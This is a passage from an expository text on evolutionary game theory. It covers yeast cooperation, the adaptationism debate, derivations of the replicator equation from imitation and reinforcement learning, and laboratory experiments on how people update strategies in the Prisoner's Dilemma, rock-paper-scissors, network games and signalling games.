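Baker's yeast can live on sucrose by making an enzyme that splits it into simpler sugars. The reaction takes place near the cell wall, and about 99% of the product drifts away to other cells. A strain that does not make the enzyme saves energy and can use the sugars its neighbours produce. When Jeff Gore and colleagues mixed producers with non-producers in 2009, the two usually settled into a stable mixture, as *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* recounts. The snowdrift game predicts this coexistence,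 whereas the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the situation resembles, predicts that producers will disappear.

The 1% that a producer keeps can matter a great deal to a starving cell. Suppose that each producer makes one unit of sugar, keeps a share e and leaks the rest, which all cells divide equally. If producers make up a fraction f of the population, a producer gets e + (1 − e)f and a non-producer gets (1 − e)f. If growth were simply proportional to sugar, a producer's advantage would be e minus the cost of the enzyme, however many others produced. One type would always win. Now let growth equal the square root of the sugar, so that the first traces count most. The same arrangement can then be any of three games:

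| Share kept | Cost of the enzyme | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | Non-producers take over (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
| 1% | 0.02 | About 6% producers (snowdrift) |
| 5% | 0.02 | Producers take over (mutual benefit) |

In the snowdrift case, a lone producer gets 0.01 units of sugar, which adds 0.1 to its growth, while producing it reduces growth by 0.02. When everyone else produces, the extra 1% of sugar that a producer keeps adds only 0.005.

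The stable mixture was itself a large part of the evidence that the yeast was playing snowdrift, so the game was partly fitted to the result rather than settled beforehand by a payoff table. A stricter test changes the share of the product that cooperators keep, or the cost of cooperating, and checks whether the outcome changes as predicted. For example, *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports that cooperation spread in yeast when cells kept more of the product for themselves. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* instead tries to reproduce the observed outcomes from the metabolism that the yeast's genes make possible.

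Studies of yeast have cast doubt on two common assumptions about cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a group does best if everyone cooperates, but MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that a yeast population can do better with some non-producers in it. Modellers also usually assume that payoffs depend on the proportions of the strategies and not on population density. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes a different yeast, in which some cells form clusters that sink quickly and single cells attach themselves to the clusters. The single cells find many clusters to exploit at high density but few at low density, where they have trouble persisting even though they grow faster. A payoff table for this yeast would need different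 numbers for each density.

### The charge of storytelling

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of telling stories about adaptation. They said biologists split an animal into separate traits and explained each as the best solution to some problem. When one explanation failed, according to them, biologists invented another of the same kind, without considering that the trait might be a by-product, an accident of history or a consequence of how the animal develops. Gould and Lewontin compared these biologists to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who thought noses were made to carry spectacles.

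Game models are open to this charge because the modeller chooses the strategies and the payoffs. When their first model failed, Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins kept the idea of a stable mixture and looked for different strategies to mix. Greeff and Kjellberg list eleven possible reasons why fig wasps produce too many daughters and consider only four unlikely.

Parker and Maynard Smith replied in 1990 that a model of this kind assumes, rather than tests, that natural selection produces the best available behaviour. It tests a specific hypothesis about the options, the payoffs and the constraints. A failed prediction shows that some part of the hypothesis is wrong, and because the model's assumptions are explicit, others can check them one by one.

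This reply is convincing when someone tests it. Riechert's explanation of the aggressive spiders could have failed if her traps had shown no immigration, or if the isolated population had been just as aggressive. Some explanations for the fig wasps are equally testable. For example, if more male than female larvae die, a mother may lay the predicted share of male eggs and still appear to produce too few sons. In one species, about 23% of male larvae died, compared with less than 7% of females, but in another species females were more likely to die. Until biologists know which pattern is typical, they cannot use higher male mortality to explain the formula's errors in general.

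But if every failure counts against a model's details and none counts against the assumption of optimality, as Parker and Maynard Smith's defence allows, successful models cannot show that the assumption is generally true. In 1994 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed testing it by building models that include natural selection and leave out other evolutionary causes, then checking whether their quantitative predictions hold for individuals as well as on average. Adaptationism, the view that selection alone is enough to explain most traits, would be correct if such models succeeded for most traits in most populations. Judging this would require counting the models' failures as well as their successes.

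Fig wasps have not yet passed this test, although biologists have long used them to show the power of selection. In 2002 Stuart West and Herre expected future work on sex ratios to consist mainly of "dotting i's and crossing t's". Twenty years later, Greeff and Kjellberg could not find any species that fitted both the predictions and the assumptions of Herre's formula. Most studies report averages, which can match the formula even if no individual mother does. Sex ratios also usually vary more between broods than they would if every egg had the same chance of being male, which may mean that mothers follow different strategies. No study has established whether such differences are inherited.

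Genetic methods can now separate the broods of mothers who shared a fig. One study using these methods found that a mother seems to respond to the size of her companion's brood, a response that would be hard to detect in the average for the whole fig.

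## From reproduction to learning: the same equation in social science

Social scientists who apply the replicator equation to conventions and norms rarely read payoffs as offspring. In *Models of Mechanisms*, the philosopher Grüne-Yanoff (2013) gives three reasons. Most people live well above subsistence, so it is unclear how following a norm would affect how many children they raise. It is also doubtful that genes could transmit anything as complex as compliance with a norm. And a convention in a small group can arise or change within days.

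The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "evolution" in these models usually means change in beliefs and norms. Someone who applies the Hawk-Dove game to people must therefore measure the prize V in something other than offspring and explain how strategies spread without births. The usual explanation is success-based learning, in which people adopt a behaviour because it has worked well for themselves or for others. In the 1990s economists derived the replicator equation from two simple forms of this learning.

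### Copying people who do better

Suppose each person in a large population uses one strategy and occasionally sees what another person, chosen at random, does and earns. If the observer earned less, they copy the other's strategy with a probability of b times the difference in earnings, where b is a constant small enough to keep the probability below 1. Otherwise, they keep their own strategy.

Let xᵢ be the share of people using strategy i and uᵢ their payoff. Users of j observe users of i at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ, and users of i observe users of j equally often. If i pays more, a fraction b(uᵢ − uⱼ) of the first group switches and nobody in the second group does. If j pays more, the movement is the other way. Either way, the net flow from j to i is b·xᵢxⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ). Adding up the flows from all strategies, and writing ū for the average payoff, gives

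dxᵢ/dt = b·xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

This is the replicator equation, with b determining only the speed.

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996; journal article 1998), the economist Karl Schlag asked why anyone should imitate in this way. The individuals in his model remember only the latest round and observe one other person. Their payoffs depend partly on luck and lie between a known minimum and maximum. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the payoffs of the strategies.

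Copying anyone who did better does not meet this requirement. If farmers can grow either a safe crop that always pays 3 or a risky one that pays 10 with a probability of 40% and otherwise nothing, the risky crop pays 4 on average. A safe-crop farmer who observes a risky-crop farmer sees a better result 40% of the time, while a risky-crop farmer who observes a safe-crop farmer sees one 60% of the time. More farmers therefore give up the risky crop than take it up, and in a large population everyone ends up growing the crop that pays less on average.

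Now suppose farmers switch with a probability equal to one-tenth of the payoff difference. A farmer who earned 3 and sees a 10 switches 70% of the time, while one who earned nothing and sees a 3 switches 30% of the time. As a result, 28% of safe growers who observe a risky crop switch to it, and 18% of risky growers who observe a safe crop switch back. The gap of ten percentage points is one-tenth of the difference between the average payoffs, so good and bad luck cancel out. Schlag proved that no rule meeting his requirement raises expected payoffs faster than this one.

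The match with the replicator equation is approximate and holds for large populations over a limited time. It also depends on how many others each person observes. In *Which one should I imitate?* (1996), Schlag let each individual observe two others, and the best rule then led to a broader class of dynamics that includes the replicator equation.

The size of each step matters too. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares reproduction with imitation when a population changes in jumps. In a Hawk-Dove game where a Hawk earns 3 from a Dove, a Dove earns 2 from a Hawk, and two of the same type earn nothing, the balance is still 60% Hawks. Suppose the population starts at 50% Hawks and each step lasts two units of time. Under reproduction, the share of Hawks rises to 57%, then 59%, and approaches 60%. Under imitation, it goes to 75%,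 then 47%, then 80%, and never settles. When the balance is closer to half and half, imitation in large steps can produce chaos.

Reproduction is steadier because a strategy's share depends on its growth relative to that of the whole population, which limits each jump in a way that imitation does not. But swings like these require people to react very strongly. Payoffs in this game range from 0 to 3, so under Schlag's rule b can be at most one-third, and with one observation per round the population settles at 60%.

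### Repeating what has paid

People can also learn from their own payoffs without observing anyone else. The standard model is a rule named after the economist John Cross. A player chooses each strategy i with probability Pᵢ, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If she chooses strategy k and earns u, Pₖ rises by u(1 − Pₖ), and every other Pⱼ falls by uPⱼ. A payoff of 1 would make her certain to repeat her choice, and a payoff of 0 would leave the probabilities unchanged.

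To find the expected change in Pᵢ, consider what she might do next. With probability Pᵢ she chooses i, and Pᵢ rises by uᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) on average. With probability Pⱼ she chooses some other strategy j, and Pᵢ falls by uⱼPᵢ. The expected change is therefore

Pᵢuᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) − Pᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Pⱼuⱼ = Pᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

where ū is her own average payoff. For example, suppose that A pays 0.6, B pays 0.4, and she is equally likely to choose either. Choosing A raises her probability of choosing it again from 0.5 to 0.8, and choosing B lowers it to 0.3. The average change is +0.05, which is also what the formula gives.

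In any one round, her probabilities jump up or down. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that the process converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit, where each round changes the probabilities only slightly. They presented the result as a "non-biological interpretation" of evolutionary game theory.

Their model describes how one person's tendency to act in a certain way changes. A population of such learners need not follow the replicator equation. Suppose half the population always chooses A and the other half always chooses B. Nobody ever changes, however much higher A's payoff is, because no one tries the alternative. If everyone instead chooses A half the time, overall use of A starts out the same, but the population moves towards the better strategy. *Reinforcement learning in population games* (Lahkar and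 Seymour, 2013) derives a more general equation that tracks how these tendencies vary between people and includes the replicator dynamics as a special case.

Imitation and reinforcement can lead to the same formula, so the way a practice spreads may not reveal how people learned it. If a new practice always pays more than the old one by a fixed amount, the replicator equation predicts an S-shaped curve, with growth that is slow at first, then rapid, then slow again. Historical records of innovations often show such curves. In 2001 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued from a formal model that social learning produces them and that learning from one's environment does not. *Cultural evolution* (Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2024) reports the philosopher Tim Lewens's objection that Henrich's definitions of the two kinds of learning overlap. Cross's rule raises a further difficulty,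 because under it average use follows an S-shaped curve without any copying if everyone begins with the same small probability of trying the new practice and each round changes that probability only slightly.

### Acting on beliefs

Imitation and reinforcement respond to payoffs that someone has already received. People may instead form a belief about what others will do and choose the best reply to it. In adaptive play, a model that the economist Peyton Young published in 1993, each player estimates how the others will play from a sample of recent rounds. She then chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff given that estimate. Her choice is added to the record that later players sample, and the oldest round drops out.

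Players who know the payoffs can adopt a strategy that nobody is using. In a population of Doves, such a player will choose Hawk immediately if they expect to meet a Dove. Imitators have no Hawk to copy, so they remain Doves forever.

Unlike imitators, belief learners also switch as quickly for a small payoff difference as for a large one. In the earlier example, the new convention pays 3 when both people follow it and the old one pays 1. When 30% of the population follows the new convention, its followers earn 0.9 on average and the others earn 0.7. Imitators switch slowly because this difference is small, but a belief learner whose sample shows 30% switches at once, just as she would at 90%.

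The learning rule people use can determine where a population ends up. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* shows that even an arbitrarily small chance of using a second learning rule can lead a population to a different equilibrium from the one it would reach with a single rule. More sophisticated rules do not necessarily lead to more sensible outcomes. Under the replicator dynamics, a strategy that always earns less than some other strategy dies out if all strategies are present at the start. But such a strategy can survive under two rules described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, both of which require people to know every available strategy and its payoff. One example is a fourth move in rock-paper-scissors that works like paper but always earns slightly less.

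Some belief learning stays closer to the replicator equation. Grüne-Yanoff cites the economist Ed Hopkins, who showed in 2002 that when belief learners' choices are somewhat random, their expected behaviour follows a noisy form of the replicator dynamics. But these models can take an extremely long time to reach their predicted outcomes. The economist Joel Sobel joked that one model's long-run predictions "only are relevant for cockroaches", because all other life would be extinct by then.

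### The idealization gap

Grüne-Yanoff argues that biologists and social scientists can use the same equation without having found the same mechanism in both domains. He compares the equation to the duck-rabbit, a drawing that looks like a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other. A German satirical magazine printed it in 1892 with the question of which animals are most similar and the answer "rabbit and duck". The joke works because one drawing can represent both animals without showing that they have much in common. Either reading requires the viewer to overlook some details, such as the wrong shape at the back of the duck's head or the rabbit's odd mouth and ears.

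Similarly, Grüne-Yanoff argues that biologists and social scientists overlook different inaccuracies in the replicator equation. Biologists, for instance, assume away sexual reproduction. Social scientists who model learning don't need that assumption, but they make others. He calls this difference an idealization gap, and thinks it is too wide for the equation to represent a single abstract mechanism with both reproduction and learning as instances.

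The gap arises partly because learners must recognise strategies. A bacterium can pass on its toxin genes without identifying anything, but a person who wants to copy a successful negotiator has to decide which part of her behaviour was the strategy, such as her opening demand, her tone, or her willingness to walk away. This usually means guessing at her intentions, and a wrong guess changes what spreads. The learning models leave out how learners recognise strategies. Cross's rule requires the least recognition, since a player only has to recognise her own choices.

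The choice of learning rule creates a larger gap. In biology, if the payoff is the rate at which an individual adds offspring, a strategy's growth must be proportional to its payoff. In learning, growth is proportional to payoff only if people use a rule like Schlag's or Cross's, and equally plausible rules give different equations. Experiments are needed to find out whether people use such rules.

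This contrast is sharp for the basic replicator equation but weaker for biology as a whole. Whether cooperation spreads on a network can depend on whether birth or death comes first, and whether Hawks reach their predicted share can depend on how genes combine, so biologists, too, must know more than the payoffs. But they have an independent theory of inheritance to guide them, whereas psychologists have no equally settled account of how people learn from success.

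Learning models also hide mistakes. In the farming example, 18% of those who grow the better crop abandon it after observing the worse one. The equation records only the net movement, which is toward the better crop, but in a small village the mistakes could decide the outcome.

### What a payoff measures

Grüne-Yanoff's last objection is specific to imitation. A person who copies others in proportion to how much better they do must be able to compare their payoffs with her own. Biologists can compare two animals' reproductive success by counting their offspring. If payoffs represent how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, the comparison is much harder, because each person's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. If Ann's payoff is 6 and Bob's is 3, Bob may copy Ann. But if we multiply all of Bob's payoffs by three, they still represent the same preferences, and now he has 9 and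 Ann may copy him.

A modeller can avoid this problem by measuring payoffs in money, which people can compare. But the same sum may matter much more to one person than to another, so money may not predict who changes strategy. Other people's earnings may also be hard to observe. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that we generally see what others do but not what they earn.

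Another option is to define a strategy's payoff as the rate at which people adopt it. This makes the replicator equation true by definition, as it is when payoffs are numbers of offspring. But the modeller can no longer fill in the payoff table from what people want or earn. A high payoff would mean only that a strategy is spreading, so it could not explain why the strategy spreads.

The objection does not apply to every derivation of the equation. Cross's rule uses only a player's own payoffs. Schlag also describes an imitation rule in which a person is more likely to switch the further her own payoff falls below the maximum, regardless of what the other person earned. In the farming example, safe growers earn 3 out of a possible 10 and would copy a risky grower 70% of the time. Risky growers would copy a safe one whenever they earned nothing, which is 60% of the time. The gap is again ten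 percentage points, so the expected movement of the population is the same. This rule does not require comparing payoffs between people, but each person must still know the highest payoff she could have had.

### Mathematics without measurement

In 2001 the economist Robert Sugden, who had used evolutionary ideas to explain conventions in the 1980s, argued that economists had adopted the mathematics of evolutionary biology without its empirical method. He was concerned that they were using evolutionary models to support the theory they already had instead of finding out how people behave. He did not object to unrealistic models as such, since he thought a credible imaginary world could teach us something about the real one.

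Economists had such a motive. Game theory usually assumes that people maximize their payoffs and play an equilibrium, and Mailath (1998) described justifying these two assumptions convincingly as a major challenge. An informal evolutionary argument was already common, namely that market forces would drive out any firm that failed to maximize profits.

Schlag derived his rule by asking what would be best for someone with little memory and information. This approach is appealing, but it did not involve observing how people imitate. Parker, by contrast, checked his predictions against dung flies, and the biologists who studied digger wasps replaced their first model because it did not fit their field data. Such data cannot refute a proof that a learning rule leads to the replicator equation.

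The complaint applies to any explanation of a norm that justifies using the replicator equation only by citing Schlag or Börgers and Sarin. They showed that certain kinds of learning would produce the equation, but this is not evidence that the norm spread through such learning. The complaint does not apply to all of economics, because experimenters have tested learning rules in the laboratory.

### Is selection the same process everywhere?

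Some theorists think that biological and social evolution have more in common than an equation. In 1970 Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. He didn't mention genes in these conditions, and he said that any entities that meet them may evolve. The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen developed this idea into a programme called Generalized Darwinism. They argue that customs and institutions compete for scarce resources, and that firms have routines that other firms can adopt, much as organisms have genes. In their view, biological and social evolution differ in detail but are instances of one abstract process. They insist that this is a claim about what societies are made of and not an analogy with biology.

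In *The Scope of Evolutionary Thinking* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Reydon disputes this. He argues that Lewontin's conditions specify when selection will occur but not how it proceeds, so they are not an explanatory model that social scientists could borrow. Biologists also explain different cases by different combinations of selection, chance, mutation, migration and other causes, and no single model covers them all. Reydon concludes that other fields take a style of thinking from biology rather than a model, and that this style is suited to explaining forms that human design does not fully account for.

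Reydon also doubts that supporters of Generalized Darwinism have identified the right populations. They group organizations by type, such as all the consumer banks in a region. Biological populations consist of organisms connected by reproduction and partly isolated from others, so that a new trait can spread within the group. Banks of the same type may not be connected in this way. A bank that merely keeps a useful routine has not reproduced it, although some philosophers and biologists now argue that selection can occur without reproduction. Reydon thinks that supporters could find suitable social populations but have not yet done so.

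The narrower claim that the replicator equation describes only selection in both domains is compatible with his point that evolution is more than selection. The learning models differ in how well they support this claim. Imitation fits Lewontin's conditions closely, because people behave differently, others copy successful behaviour more often, and the copy resembles the original. People who observe one another also form the kind of connected population Reydon asks for. Reinforcement fits less well, because the competing variants are possible actions of one person. Adaptive play does not fit, because a player can choose a strategy that no one has used before, so the new behaviour has no parent.

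Grüne-Yanoff's conclusion is therefore most convincing for belief learning and least convincing for imitation. Even if imitation and reproduction share a process of selection, a social scientist would still have to find out, for the norm she wants to explain, who copies whom, how accurately, and what counts as success.

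## Do people change their behaviour as the models assume?

Experimenters can test a learning rule by paying people to play a game repeatedly and recording when they change what they do. Such experiments confirm that people respond to payoffs, and have produced patterns that the models predict, such as cycles in rock-paper-scissors and conventions about what a signal means. But they give much less support to the rules from which economists derived the replicator equation. People try out new behaviour far more often than most models allow. They also often react to their own last result, or to what others did, whereas the models assume that they compare what others earned.

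### Copying the best neighbour

Many models of cooperation assume that people copy whichever neighbour earned the most, or keep their own strategy if nobody did better. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues tested this in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) by having 400 German students play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 25 rounds in groups of 16. In each round, a student made a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applied to all four of their neighbours. With each neighbour, a student earned 0.30 euros if both cooperated and 0.10 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 0.40 and the cooperator got nothing. After each round, the students saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. In 15 groups they kept the same neighbours throughout, and in the other ten the experimenters reshuffled everyone after each round.

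In the groups with fixed neighbours, 62% of choices initially fitted the rule, but someone tossing a coin between two options would fit it half the time. Traulsen and colleagues used a model that allowed for such chance matches and estimated that only 24% of the early choices came from imitation. The fit improved as the game went on, but some of the matches required no copying. In almost a quarter of all decisions, a defector had only defecting neighbours and could fit the rule by defecting again.

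Even these defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time, though there were only 45 such cases. Theorists treat such changes as mutations and usually assume they are rare. The switches may not have been random, since a student among cooperators might defect to exploit them. Switching this often breaks up the clusters that cooperators need. Cooperation began at about 70% and declined in much the same way whether neighbours were fixed or changing. *The Future of Social Experimenting*, a commentary on the experiment, notes that this result applies to the time spans that a laboratory can cover.

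The more a neighbour with the other strategy had earned, the more likely the students were to adopt that strategy. But defectors were more reluctant to change than cooperators, whereas under Schlag's rule only the difference in payoffs matters. Students were also most likely to cooperate when all four neighbours had done so, which is when defecting pays best. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the decisions and found that students updated in the same way whether or not their neighbours were fixed, and that this way differed from the rules that lead to cooperation in most simulations.

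### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

Several early experiments did not find the cycles that the replicator equation predicts for rock-paper-scissors. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, suspected that the usual procedure, in which everyone chooses at the same moment, was partly responsible. They had 11 groups of eight people play in three-minute periods. In some periods, players could change their mixture of the three moves whenever they liked, and each played against the average of the group. A coloured map on the screen showed what every mixture would earn at that moment.

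Each group played some of three versions of the game, all with the same equilibrium of 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. Theory predicted that swings would die out in one version, the stable game, and persist in the other two, the unstable games. One of the unstable games reversed the order in which the moves beat each other. When players could adjust continuously, the groups cycled in the predicted direction in all three versions, including the reversed one. The swings were larger in the unstable games, as predicted, but in the stable game they settled at a smaller size instead of dying out.

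The size of the swings counts against the replicator equation, which predicts that swings in the unstable games will grow until nearly everyone is using one move, then nearly everyone is using another. The observed swings were even smaller than those expected if people always chose the best reply to what the group was doing. Cason and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with people choosing best replies imprecisely.

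However, the design favoured that conclusion. The screen showed players what each mixture would earn, the information needed to choose a best reply. For other players, it showed only the group's average choices and earnings, so nobody could identify a successful individual and copy them. The experiment is good evidence that human populations cycle, but it cannot show whether people would rather calculate or imitate when they can do either.

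Cason and colleagues found no significant cycles in the stable game when all eight players had to choose at the same time. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) attributes this result to two mathematical mistakes in their counting, and reports significant cycles after correcting them.

In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) report a larger experiment that also found cycles when players chose simultaneously. They divided 360 students into 60 groups of six, and in each of 300 rounds a computer paired the members of each group at random. A tie paid 1, a loss paid nothing, and a win paid between 1.1 and 100, depending on the group. Overall, the students chose each move about a third of the time, as the Nash equilibrium predicts. But the groups drifted from slightly too much rock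 to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again, completing a cycle every 32 to 56 rounds on average. The cycling did not weaken in the second half of the game, and the size of the prize had no detectable effect on its speed.

Under the replicator equation, the cycles should have died out in groups where a win paid more than 2. They persisted, but this is not decisive evidence against the equation, because chance can keep a population of six away from its equilibrium indefinitely. The individual choices are better evidence. Winners tended to repeat their move. When a win paid at least 2, losers were most likely to switch to the move that would have beaten their opponent. A student whose rock had just lost to paper tended to play scissors next, whereas someone who copied success would have played paper.

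Wang and colleagues built a model in which players react only to whether they have just won, lost or tied. With reactions estimated from the experiment, the model closely reproduced the speed of the cycles. For groups in which a win paid 2, for example, it gave 0.026 circuits per round, compared with 0.027 in the data. Such simple reactions are therefore enough to produce the cycles, even if no player copies another or knows what the whole group is doing. Because the reactions were estimated from the same groups, the match does not show that the model would predict how new groups behave.

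### Do networks help people cooperate?

Many models predict that networks help cooperators survive, but the largest experiment to test this at the time found no such effect. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with 1,229 Spanish high-school students. Of these, 625 played on a lattice, where each had four neighbours, and 604 on an irregular network, where each had between two and 16. Simulations had suggested that irregular networks would especially favour cooperation. On both networks, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% over 51 rounds. The same students then played 59 rounds with neighbours who changed every round, and cooperation was low from the start. This treatment always came second, so the low initial cooperation may have been due to disappointment from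 the earlier rounds.

The students could see their neighbours' earnings, but these did not help predict their next move. Their choices depended on their neighbours' previous moves and their own. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had also cooperated. Those who had just defected responded little to their neighbours' cooperation, or even took advantage of it. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had already found a similar mixture of defectors, cooperators and conditional cooperators on a smaller lattice. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* put such a mixture into a model and predicted that the network would make no difference. The experiment with 1,229 students confirmed this.

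Two years later, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, found that networks could help sustain cooperation after all. They tested the b/c > k rule, which says that cooperation can persist if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours. In their first experiment, 109 Yale students each had two neighbours on a virtual ring, and the ratio was 6. Cooperation stayed high for 50 rounds when neighbours were fixed but declined when the experimenters reshuffled them.

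In a second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played for 15 rounds, with ratios (b/c) of 2, 4 or 6 and two, four or six neighbours (k). Where b/c exceeded k, cooperation levelled off after an initial fall, and cooperators formed clusters. In the other combinations, cooperation kept falling and no clusters formed. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for b/c, so a higher ratio alone could not explain it. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours, cooperation again declined.

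Rand and colleagues pointed out that most earlier experiments had not met the condition. Traulsen's students, for example, had four neighbours and a ratio of 3. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, found that contributions to a shared fund did not depend on which of five networks connected the 24 players. Their experiment did not meet the condition either, because players had five neighbours and an effective ratio of 2.67.

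This does not explain the Spanish result. The generalized ratio for payoffs like those in the Spanish experiment is 5.67, well above the 4 required on a lattice where each player has four neighbours. Rand and colleagues noted that each Spanish network was run only once and that teenagers may have experimented more than older participants. Spontaneous switching raises the ratio that cooperation requires. Cooperators in Rand's favourable treatments defected spontaneously 5.1% of the time, which would raise the requirement from 4 to 4.99. A somewhat higher rate in Spain could have pushed it past 5.67. That would reconcile the two experiments, but nobody has tested it by repeating the Spanish experiment with several groups and older players.

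Even where the b/c > k condition correctly predicts cooperation, people may not be copying successful neighbours, as the theory behind it assumes. Rand and colleagues offer a simpler reason why the condition might work. With a ratio of 6 and two neighbours, a cooperator pays 2 and gets 6 back if just one neighbour cooperates. With a ratio of 4 and six neighbours, she pays 6 and gets back only 4. The condition therefore also identifies the games in which one cooperative neighbour is enough to keep a cooperator from losing. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would behave much as the theory predicts without copying anyone. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, simulated players who learn by reinforcement also cooperate more with fixed neighbours when the ratio is 6 and they have two neighbours, but not when the ratio is 2.

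The fixed networks in these experiments also kept participants from dropping uncooperative partners, as people do in daily life. In Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, cooperation stayed high when participants could change their connections often, because they broke links with defectors and formed new ones with cooperators. Cooperation failed when they could change their connections only rarely.

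The effect of a network may also depend on who holds which position in it. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, published in 2025, reports an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The researchers identified the responders who cared most about fairness. When these people held the best-connected positions in an irregular network, fair offers became more common. A model whose players differ only in their current strategy cannot represent this effect, because it depended on stable differences between people.

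### Learning to signal

The signalling game is a good test of the dynamics because the replicator equation predicts when learning should fail. More populations should end up pooling as the odds of the two states become more unequal. Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues tested this in *David Lewis in the Lab*, using 20 sessions of 12 students each. Half the students in each session were senders and half were receivers, and the computer paired them anew in each of 60 rounds. The signals were symbols such as @ and %, so that none had an obvious meaning. After each round, students learned only what had happened in their own pair.

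| States | Groups that developed a signalling system |
|---|---|
| Two, equally likely | 4 of 4 |
| Two, with odds of 70 to 30 | 7 of 8 |
| Two, with odds of 90 to 10 | 4 of 8 |
| Three, equally likely | 3 of 10 |

The results for two states follow the predicted order, although there were few groups and each played two versions of the game. The results for three states are harder to judge because most of the ten groups were still improving and had not settled on any system by the last round. None got stuck in partial communication, which occasionally happens in simulated populations.

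People learned to signal much faster than simulated players did. With two equally likely states, most students were using the signals consistently by the 30th round. When Bruner and colleagues simulated the experiment with a standard reinforcement rule, the simulated players took an average of 6,789 rounds to reach a success rate of 95%. The simulated players also found two states with unequal odds harder than three equally likely ones, whereas people found three states harder. Because the students already knew what communication is, and the instructions called the sender's choice a "signal", their success is weaker evidence about how signalling could begin among animals that have never done it.

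Cochran and Barrett (2021), in *How signaling conventions are established*, found that the rule people use in such games resembles win-stay/lose-shift with inertia, in which a person repeats what has just worked and changes after failures, though not necessarily after the first one. As in Cross's rule, people learn from their own payoffs, but someone who drops a signal after one or two failures changes their behaviour in much larger steps than the replicator equation describes.

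### Success, popularity and prestige

In many of these experiments people seem to learn mainly from their own results, but they copy success in some settings. In 2007 the economists Jose Apesteguia, Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler reported an experiment in which participants acted as competing firms and the researchers varied whose results each participant could see. Participants imitated more successful choices, and did so more often when the difference in profit was larger, as Schlag's rule requires. Their play also differed according to whether they observed their direct competitors or firms in other markets.

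When people copy the majority, a common practice can spread even if it pays no better than the alternative. If 70% of a population uses a practice and newcomers each copy someone at random, the share stays at 70% on average. Conformists adopt the common practice more than 70% of the time, so its share grows, and a superior but rare practice may never spread. In 2008 Charles Efferson and colleagues tested for conformity by showing some participants how many others had chosen each of two technologies, but not what those others had earned, so participants couldn't copy the most successful. Many participants were conformists in this strict sense, though others paid little attention to the majority.

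Most experiments on cooperation cannot cleanly separate following a majority from returning a favour. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) cites clear evidence that cooperative and selfish behaviour spread from person to person, but someone who cooperates after meeting cooperators may be returning a favour. The students in Traulsen's experiment were most likely to cooperate when all their neighbours did, yet even then fewer than half cooperated, so they were not strong conformists.

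People also copy individuals whom others respect. In a 2012 study by Maciej Chudek and colleagues, children aged three and four saw bystanders watch one adult for ten seconds and ignore another. The odds that a child would learn from the watched adult were more than twice as high, even though the children had no information about which adult was more successful. If adults choose whom to copy in the same way, a norm could spread because admired people follow it. A payoff table that lists only what people gain by following the norm would not predict this.

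People's own past behaviour also affects what they do next. The moody cooperators in Spain were more likely to cooperate if they had just done so. The rock-paper-scissors players repeated their last move more often than they switched to either alternative, especially when winning paid little more than a tie. If everyone shared such habits equally, they might only slow the population's change. But if cooperators and defectors differ in how readily they change, as they did among Traulsen's students, habits can also alter where the population ends up.

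### Pineapples in Ghana and harvests in Illinois

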